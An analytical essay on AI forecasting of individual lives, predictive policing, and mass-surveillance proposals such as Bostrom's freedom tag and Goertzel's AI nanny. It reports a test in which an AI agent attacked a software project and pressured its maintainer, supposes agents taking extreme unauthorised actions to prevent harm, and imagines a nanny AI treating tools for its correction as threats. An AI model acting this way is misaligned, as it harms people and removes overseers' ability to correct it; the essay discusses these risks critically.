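AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people who have exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. But the gap has also nearly closed on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and bots compete in the same season. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

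Forecasters have far more to go on when predicting an election, including news coverage and past elections, than when predicting whether one teenager will attack a school. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top forecasters on traditional questions, but says we still need to learn how well it does on other kinds, such as how much one event would change the chance of another. Preventive work depends on questions like these, including whether a police visit would make an attack less likely.

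Researchers have also built "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person based on that person's past answers to questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins with an average accuracy of 71.7%. The twins did well, since people who answer the same questions twice match their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. However, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can achieve a low average error by predicting what most people would say, and the models it tested often did roughly that. This is a serious problem for predicting violence, which is so rare that a model that expects nobody to attack anyone will have a tiny average error.

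A more capable model's better reading should help most when it has substantial text to read. With the whole file, it could notice that prosecutors had dropped a charge, or that an alarming sentence came from a homework essay. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, compare scientific papers by their abstracts. In one setting, this improved the precision of their citation analysis as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. They also gave the model data on 1,003 drug defendants, but the data contained only demographic details and criminal records. When they asked it directly who would reoffend, it predicted that nobody would. They then asked it which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend.

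The evidence on threat assessment is weaker. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) gave language models short descriptions of conflicts and found that their responses varied by model and by the demographic persona each was told to adopt. It also notes that such models can miss what happens offline. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a review of more than 30 years of research, considers complex models unlikely to beat classic ones on the data the field mostly has. The review favours updating predictions over time, because some factors raise the risk of violence mainly in the week after they occur. A model that reads a person's messages every day might capture these short-term changes in risk, which a form filled in at arrest can't, but it would have to monitor that person continuously.

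Auditing may be the safest use of better models. In an afternoon, a model could check all 637 files in Operation LASER's database against the written criteria and give the doubtful ones to a person. It could also reread a sample of dismissed alerts to look for any that were wrongly dismissed. But someone would still have to order the audit and act on the results.

### How predictable are individual lives?

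The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers had data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They asked research teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. Teams could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for others. The organisers scored the 160 entries with this measure:

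R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so they were mostly wrong about the same families.

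The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53), but these change slowly or follow from earlier measurements. The paper used standard machine-learning methods and data from only about 2,100 families, so it is still unclear whether newer methods would do better.

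Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) think newer methods can. For *LifeSentence*, they trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on life histories written out as text, because they believe older methods lose information by ignoring the order of events. A Dutch contest had already tested two similar ideas with far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Some teams used government records covering about six million people, and others used a survey of 1,382. The table gives results for the best model of each kind. F1 combines precision p and sensitivity s in one score, 2ps / (p + s).

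| Data | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | Estimated ceiling for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | 64% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Survey | 66% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.86–0.94 |

A language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees. The five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

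The ceiling comes from a simulation of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Two couples with identical histories and plans can have different outcomes, and no model could tell them apart beforehand. The best scores are still below the ceiling, so models could still improve. Violence surely depends on chance too, for example on whether an argument breaks out when someone has a gun nearby, but nobody has calculated a comparable ceiling for it.

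The survey did well mainly because it asked people about their intentions. A model using only whether and when they planned to have children scored 0.64, and the best models got much worse without that information. This is the strongest argument that a system reading private conversations could outperform one using Chicago's arrest records. But survey respondents have little reason to lie about wanting a baby, while someone planning a murder has a strong reason to hide it. Many people who write about violence also don't intend to commit any.

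### Why good predictions would not be enough

A more capable model still learns whatever its records measure. If it trains on the Florida speeding citations, it will learn both which drivers speed and which ones officers cite. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives an example from medicine. A widely used tool predicted healthcare costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but hospitals used it to find people who needed care. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed that.

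Missing outcomes are a harder test of whether capability helps, because a skilled analyst can sometimes correct for them. Zhang and Coston asked 11 AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write software that predicts, for example, what would happen to a child if officials did not intervene. The records included children whom officials had helped, so software trained on everyone would underestimate the danger that children who respond well to help would face without it. One solution is to train only on cases where nobody intervened. The table shows how often the AI models' code dealt with the problem when the prompt gave no hint.

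| Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

The newer models did better, and they almost always got it right once the prompt explained the intervention and how officials would use the predictions. But in 57% of their child welfare answers without a hint, they mentioned the problem and then wrote code that didn't solve it.

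Even the correct code depends on the records including everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, which the data can't confirm. The records in the earlier bail example left out one such factor, whether the defendant had a relative in the courtroom, so a brilliant analyst using them would get the same wrong answer as a crude tool.

Disagreement about fairness would survive too, since somebody must still decide which kind of inequality between groups to accept unless the predictions are perfect.

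Better prediction also can't fix a bad intervention. Even if Pasco County's software had identified future burglars perfectly, deputies would still have been citing their parents for long grass. Even a good intervention won't help everyone at high risk. Tutoring would help a student who is likely to leave school because they are struggling in class, but not one who is likely to leave because their family is moving away. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the benefits of better predictions with those of wider access to help. If a programme has places for only 100 of the 500 people it has already identified as likely to be shot, adding 400 places may well prevent more shootings than ranking those people more accurately.

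### The argument against predicting individuals

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that these problems are built into a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. This includes COMPAS but not PredPol, which makes predictions about places. They identify seven flaws:

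- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The data measure a substitute for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people a tool assesses differ from those it learned from. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data.
- Life outcomes are hard to predict.
- Adjusting an algorithm can't remove the causes of differences between groups.
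- Letting people properly contest decisions uses up much of the labour the tool saves.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

Wang and colleagues checked eight prominent tools for all seven flaws and found at least partial evidence in every case. The flaws undermine developers' claims that such tools are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues therefore want any such system treated as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. At present, critics usually have to prove harm after a tool is in use.

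One reply is that the flaws may be real but small, and a tool with several small flaws may still do more good than harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on the eight tools is partial or circumstantial. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimates that a better bail algorithm in New York City could prevent about 1,000 jail stays a year and save the government $34.5 million, more than the software would cost. The city's old algorithm, in use since 2003, would have recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommends release for 84% of both groups.

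Ludwig runs the research centre that helped build the new algorithm, and its formal evaluation was unfinished when they wrote. Their estimate assumes that judges would change their decisions in 5% of cases, which is plausible given that decisions shifted by about six percentage points in Dane County and Utah. But the Dane County trial found no significant change in days spent in jail, so changing judges' decisions may not produce the savings.

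People also disagree about whether prediction alone can ever be enough. Supporters of relying on prediction compare some policy decisions to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem that simple. Pretrial detention comes close if we care only about missed court dates, because a defendant in jail can't miss court. The comparison fits much less well if we also care about the defendant's job and what he does after release.

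The two sides disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Ludwig and colleagues want more research and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion. Developers who ran a randomised trial of their tool and found that it reduced jailing without increasing crime would have a good answer to most of the seven objections. Putting the burden of proof on developers seems right for detention and police visits, as long as they can still run such trials.

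### What could get worse

Very capable models could lead many institutions to make the same mistake. Suppose ten agencies each wrongly flag 1% of harmless people. If their errors are independent, a harmless person has almost no chance of being flagged by all ten. If they all use the same model and the same data, the chance is 1%, and ten matching flags will look like overwhelming evidence. With a shared model, though, an error found once can be corrected everywhere.

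A human reviewer may not be fully independent of a language model either. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) found that people were better than COMPAS at identifying defendants who would reoffend, while COMPAS was better at identifying those who wouldn't. Differences like these make a second opinion useful. But *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) found that language models' decisions resembled people's much more than they resembled COMPAS's. Those models are old, but current ones also learn from human writing, so a person checking a current model's flags may share some of its mistakes.

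People can also learn to avoid detection. Defendants assessed with COMPAS were asked whether they agreed that some people must be "treated roughly or beaten up" to send a message, and most could guess which answer would look better. A chatbot is harder to fool than a questionnaire, but a user can ask another chatbot how to rephrase a plan. Careful planners are more likely to do this than teenagers making jokes. In the invented city, if half of the 90 violent people the system catches learned to evade it and harmless people didn't change their behaviour, precision would fall from 0.9% to about 0.4%.

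Cheaper analysis may widen surveillance more than better accuracy does. Lowe and colleagues' model made nearly 100,000 comparisons between defendants for $6. When officers had to read every file, their time limited how many people they could watch. Without that limit, an agency can extend monitoring from a few hundred suspects to everyone, which lowers the base rate and so increases the share of flags that are false.

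Finally, reviewers may defer to a system whose reasoning they can't check. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert data analysts worked with AI agents whose preferences researchers had assigned at random. The analysts followed those preferences in 86% of choices about how to do the analysis. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, but the analysts were experts working in their own field, and a patrol officer with little time is unlikely to be more sceptical.

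Facial recognition shows how far people can defer to a system's output. Laperruque describes at least three cases reported over the past year in which someone spent months in jail because of a wrong match. Bennie Thompson, a senior member of Congress, said immigration officials told him that they treat an apparent match in their app as "definitive", and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. If this account is accurate, they have given up the check that could most easily expose an error.

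### When the system can act

PredPol could send a patrol car to the wrong street, but it could not take action there itself. An AI agent with email, passwords and permission to act could lock someone's account, contact an employer or break into a device while trying to prevent a crime. It could cause harm even if its prediction was right, because a correct suspicion doesn't justify every response. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent attacked a real software project and tried to pressure its maintainer, though the institute reported that no harm resulted.

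The instruction to prevent harm may encourage such behaviour. The worse a harm would be, the less likely it has to be before acting seems worthwhile, so an agent that overestimates a threat could justify extreme measures on weak evidence. A more capable agent would probably judge better on average, but it could also do more damage before anyone noticed a mistake. Limiting what the agent can access is therefore a more reliable safeguard than relying on its judgment, although an agent that can only send reports will sometimes be too slow to prevent harm.

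### Is human judgment any better?

The strongest objection to all of this is that people make these decisions badly too. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment can be inconsistent, biased and opaque. Ludwig and colleagues report that judges in New York jailed about 10% of defendants with almost no predicted risk, but released nearly half of some groups with a predicted risk of up to 80%. A judge can explain a decision, but the explanation may not be the real reason. Rejecting a flawed algorithm would make little sense if the judge who decides instead is worse.

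This objection is persuasive for bail, where somebody has to decide. It is much weaker for a system that scans millions of conversations, because the realistic alternative is to leave most of them unread and rely on reports from friends, teachers and victims. That would miss some attackers, but the false alarms from scanning would add to human errors rather than replace them.

There are other options besides a person and the most capable model available. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple formula with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A defendant could check such a formula by hand. For scarce help, such as places on a jobs programme, Wang and colleagues suggest published eligibility rules or a lottery among everyone who qualifies.

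One clear advantage of software over a judge is that researchers can test it on thousands of invented cases. They can change only a defendant's race or address, run each case again and see whether the answer changes. This wouldn't work with a judge, who would remember the earlier version. Researchers can test a police system this way only if the agency or its supplier gives them access.

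## Should AI watch everyone to prevent a catastrophe?

A city can survive burglaries and shootings, so it makes sense to weigh the cases that police miss against the false alarms. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a single missed case could devastate civilisation, governments might need the ability to watch everyone all the time.

### Bostrom's argument

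Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided one through luck, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have invented it.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In that imagined world, a ban on nuclear physics wouldn't keep the secret for long, and nobody could confiscate all the glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

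The argument for surveillance has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, somebody may discover an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.
3. Ordinary policing can't stop them all. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and even well-run countries fail to prevent every murder.
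4. Governments would therefore need to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack, which requires close, constant monitoring.
5. A country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger every other country, so the world would also need an authority strong enough to make it comply.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

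Bostrom finds gentler remedies too weak. He thinks stopping all invention would be a disaster in itself, though slowing the most dangerous research could buy time. He suggests that persuading half of all would-be attackers not to want destruction might cut the risk by only 5–10%, because an unknown weapon might take anywhere from one attacker to a thousand to devastate civilisation.

The argument for watching individuals applies mainly to weapons that individuals could use. Bostrom also discusses arms races in which striking first gives an advantage. He thinks stronger control of citizens could make that situation worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that could tax and conscript effectively.

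He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his view, the possibility that it is true is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he does not say whether the reasons for doing so outweigh the reasons against.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with an imagined "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how else governments could use such a system.

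He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Human review might also be feasible. If the AI wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once a year, officers would face about 22 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 460,000 officers working eight-hour shifts.

Bostrom also mentions that a frightened government without universal monitoring might adopt a cruder policy of jailing anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, had more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A milder version would bar the suspects from dangerous equipment or require only them to wear the tag.

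### Goertzel's AI nanny

Officers make the decisions in Bostrom's example, but in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a system that would act by itself, the highest grade of preventive mandate. It would be smarter than people by about as much as people are smarter than apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its job would be to keep humanity safe until we worked out how to build much more powerful AI that we could trust.

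Goertzel would give the nanny a fixed set of goals. It should help abolish disease and scarcity, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and prevent technologies that threaten its other goals. It should also hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage, and that human regulators are too slow to keep up. He compares the nanny to government, which he finds offensive but necessary.

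Goertzel answers the objection that the nanny might become a dictator by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, which an AI need not share. He is more concerned that the nanny might misinterpret its goals. He proposes making it open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood, though he concedes that it could misunderstand that instruction too. The Alignment Forum's page on *Nanny AI* describes an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems it is supposed to give us time to solve.

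That objection seems strong, especially because the nanny's goal is to prevent threatening technologies. If it had misunderstood its task, it might treat a tool for correcting it as one of those threats. Pasco County's residents could at least sue the sheriff, but nobody could overrule a mistaken nanny that controlled the police, the robots and the means of replacing it.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

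Recent proposals are narrower, and several concern the development of AI itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. The institute considers AI far smarter than humans likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and some AI research, and would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but think that racing to build superintelligence creates more.

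A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods for checking such a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI that reads a company's code for banned work, monitoring software on researchers' computers, polygraphs and sting operations. Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering the most useful against secret projects. He warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression.

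Narrowing the search only partly solves the problem of false alarms, as polygraph testing shows. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant. Suppose there are 20,000, of whom 20 secretly do banned work, and a polygraph catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent. It would flag 16 guilty researchers and 1,998 innocent ones, so about 0.8% of those flagged would be guilty. Scher says that even weak signals could prompt further investigation, which is reasonable if that means another interview, but not if it means losing a job.

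Other proposals would monitor machines. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) suggests "policing agents", AI systems that watch other AI systems and step in when their behaviour crosses a set threshold of risk. A false alarm might then only pause a program. But the paper also notes that policing agents could become a new form of surveillance. An agent that reads everything another AI does for its user also reads the user's requests.

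AI companies already do some monitoring for catastrophic misuse. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, made public by Anthropic, in which people asked Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins while hiding which country they were in. Such a request is much better evidence than an angry diary entry, since the help itself could be a step towards a weapon. However, some people have innocent reasons to hide their location, and scientists study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines.

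### Why nobody could measure its accuracy

Bostrom's system has one advantage over most predictive policing because the freedom tag is meant to detect preparations already under way, whereas Chicago's list relied on whom a person had been arrested with. Seeing someone assemble a bomb is far better evidence of a planned attack than that kind of link. But Bostrom recognises that this advantage depends on dangerous preparations looking different from innocent ones. In a biology laboratory, they may look much the same.

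Even his assumption of one attacker in a million is a very low base rate, implying 8,000 attackers among eight billion people. With the error rates from the invented city (90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate), the system would correctly flag 7,200 of them and wrongly flag 80 million other people, so only about one flag in 11,000 would be right.

Those figures are guesses and would be hard to replace with measurements. Bostrom names two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Two groups are far too few to train a model or estimate its sensitivity. Precision would also be hard to measure, because after an early arrest no one could observe whether the suspect would have attacked, and detention before trial hides outcomes in the same way. Years without an attack would be little evidence that the system worked.

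Testers could stage attacks, such as pretending to prepare a weapon, and count how often the system detected them. This would expose major failures, but it would measure the system's sensitivity only to plots the testers had thought of, and it wouldn't show how many of the strangers it flagged were dangerous.

The system would also need extremely high sensitivity. If any one of the 8,000 could devastate civilisation alone, a sensitivity of 90% would leave 800 people free to do it. Even a 50% chance of missing nobody would require a sensitivity of about 99.991%, assuming that each miss is independent. The violence flag in Bernalillo County had a sensitivity of 31%. A more capable AI would surely do better, but no one could confirm that it had reached 99.991%.

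### What vast stakes do to the threshold

By the earlier formula, acting on a flag does more good than harm when its precision exceeds C / (B + C), where C is the harm of a false alarm and B is the benefit of stopping a true case. The table uses the earlier figures of 1,000 units of harm for a violent crime and 500 for detaining a harmless person. For simplicity, it also counts each death as 1,000 units.

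| Harm that detention would prevent | B | Chance of guilt needed to justify detention |
|---|---|---|
| One violent crime | 1,000 | 1 in 3 |
| An attack that kills 1,000 people | 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| An attack that kills a million people | 1 billion | 1 in 2 million |
| The death of 15% of humanity | 1.2 trillion | 1 in 2.4 billion |

No investigator can tell a risk of one in 2.4 billion from no risk. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, the last threshold would rise only to one in 2.4 million, and someone with a biology degree and a bad temper might exceed that. The formula was useful earlier because some policies failed it, but with stakes this large almost none do, so it can't help us choose between a careful policy and a reckless one. Bostrom's hypothetical government, which jails people at a 1% risk, would demand far stronger evidence than the formula requires.

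A defender of surveillance can accept all of this and reply that one missed case could do more harm than all the false alarms combined. Jailing a hundred innocent people for each of 8,000 plotters would mean 800,000 wrongful detentions, or 400 million units of harm in the example. The death of 15% of humanity would be 3,000 times worse. If people could destroy cities with glass and batteries, I expect most of us would accept terrible injustices to stop them, and I would find it hard to call that irrational.

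The reply is weaker before such a weapon exists, which is when governments might have to start building the system. The expected benefit then depends on guesses about whether anyone will invent the weapon and whether detention would stop the people who wanted to use it. Urgency can also lead officials to neglect other responses. Andrejevic (2017), in *To Preempt a Thief*, argues that if officials assume they cannot deter their targets, total monitoring looks necessary and asking about causes looks like doing nothing. He cites Senator Barbara Boxer, who told a reporter asking about the root causes of Islamic State, "I'll leave that to you."

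### The risk of lasting tyranny

The surveillance system could cause a disaster. Bostrom grants that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone more guarded and conventional. He writes that if a bad enough ideology took over a world government, political progress might end permanently, because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

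Including this risk changes the calculation. The system is worth having only if

qD > rT + K

- q is the amount by which the system lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and D is the harm a catastrophe would do.
- r is the amount by which it raises the chance of lasting tyranny, and T is the harm of that tyranny.
- K is everything else, including running costs and ordinary false alarms.

Suppose tyranny and catastrophe would be equally bad. A surveillance system that lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points but raised the chance of tyranny by three would do more harm than good. If we swap the two numbers, it could be well worth having. Nobody can measure either change in probability, so the size of the catastrophe can't settle whether to build the system.

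Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He adds that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and show each official only the information they need. He doesn't claim to know how well this would work.

Bostrom's argument for building the surveillance system early makes the problem harder. If a blogger explained how to turn a published result into a weapon, governments would have only hours or days to respond, so they would need the system already in place. They could build it and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to put it into full use.

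The policing record gives some reason to doubt that the system would stay unused. Chicago's list and the Border Patrol's cameras were both put to new uses, though neither cost anything like a trillion dollars a year. Bostrom expects the freedom tag to save money overall because it would help with ordinary crime. But his argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, so it doesn't justify the uses that would produce the savings. Xinjiang's platform helped fill the region's camps using only simple rules, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) adds that AI greatly reduces the labour that mass surveillance requires and that such practices aren't confined to authoritarian countries.

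In fairness to Bostrom, several American predictive policing programmes ended after journalists, campaigners and litigants exposed their faults, so such programmes don't inevitably grow. But the police couldn't watch these critics constantly, as an AI system that monitors everyone could.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects the idea that a dominant power has to watch everyone. He argues that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it to attack, and would rather make the world less vulnerable. A reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* agrees that it is better to protect potential victims than to hunt attackers, but says that hunting attackers is sometimes the only option. We deal with murder by catching murderers, for example, because we can't give everyone body armour. Each side seems right about some weapons. Clean indoor air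 would protect people from many viruses, whoever released them, but nothing comparable would protect a city from a nuclear bomb.

### Guarding materials instead of people

A third option is to guard the things an attacker needs. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as running background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a record of each transfer.

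Screening DNA orders works roughly like this:

1. A customer sends a company the genetic sequence that he or she wants.
2. Software compares it with sequences from known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If it matches, staff check who the customer is and why he or she needs it.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it.

Screening orders also produces mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that attackers place ten of a million orders, and the software catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.09%, a tenth of that in the invented city. But a false alarm here means some paperwork and a few days' delay for a scientist, so C is much smaller, and a very low precision is acceptable without assuming a vast B.

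| Problem in the policing record | Watching everyone | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| What a false alarm does | May lead to a police visit or detention | Delays an order |
| Skewed records | Past arrests may influence who looks suspicious | The sequence is the main evidence |
| Unknown misses | Staged plots test only part of the system | Inspectors can place test orders with every company |
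| Spread to new uses | Recordings of everyone's life suit almost any purpose | Order records have few other uses |

Screening still has problems. A determined attacker could split an order between companies or find one that doesn't screen, and Bostrom notes that people can look for countries with laxer rules. Customer checks can also be unfair to scientists at small or unfamiliar institutions. Legitimate customers may also be dangerous. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, point to Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

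New viruses are also a problem, because checks against a database of known pathogens may miss them. Scientists have recently used AI to produce some, and *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building several layers of defence before anyone uses such methods to make a weapon. One layer is early detection. The Belfer Center proposes combining data from clinics, sewage and air samples to spot outbreaks sooner. Testing a city's sewage doesn't require predictions about any of its residents, and a false alarm can simply lead to more tests.

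Early detection would also help with accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may lead more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories to work with dangerous materials. Most of these people mean no harm, so even a perfect search for malicious intent would miss the danger. Training and safer equipment would reduce the risk more than a police visit would.

Controls on materials work only while the materials are scarce. Advanced AI chips suit such controls because they are expensive and few companies make them. But Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the new methods behind two leading AI models. That is below the draft treaty's limit of 16, so such research could continue on chips that nobody monitors. The proposals therefore also include interviews, polygraphs and monitoring of researchers.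 Bostrom's imagined bomb made from glass and a battery is an extreme case, because shops couldn't screen everyone who buys glass or batteries.
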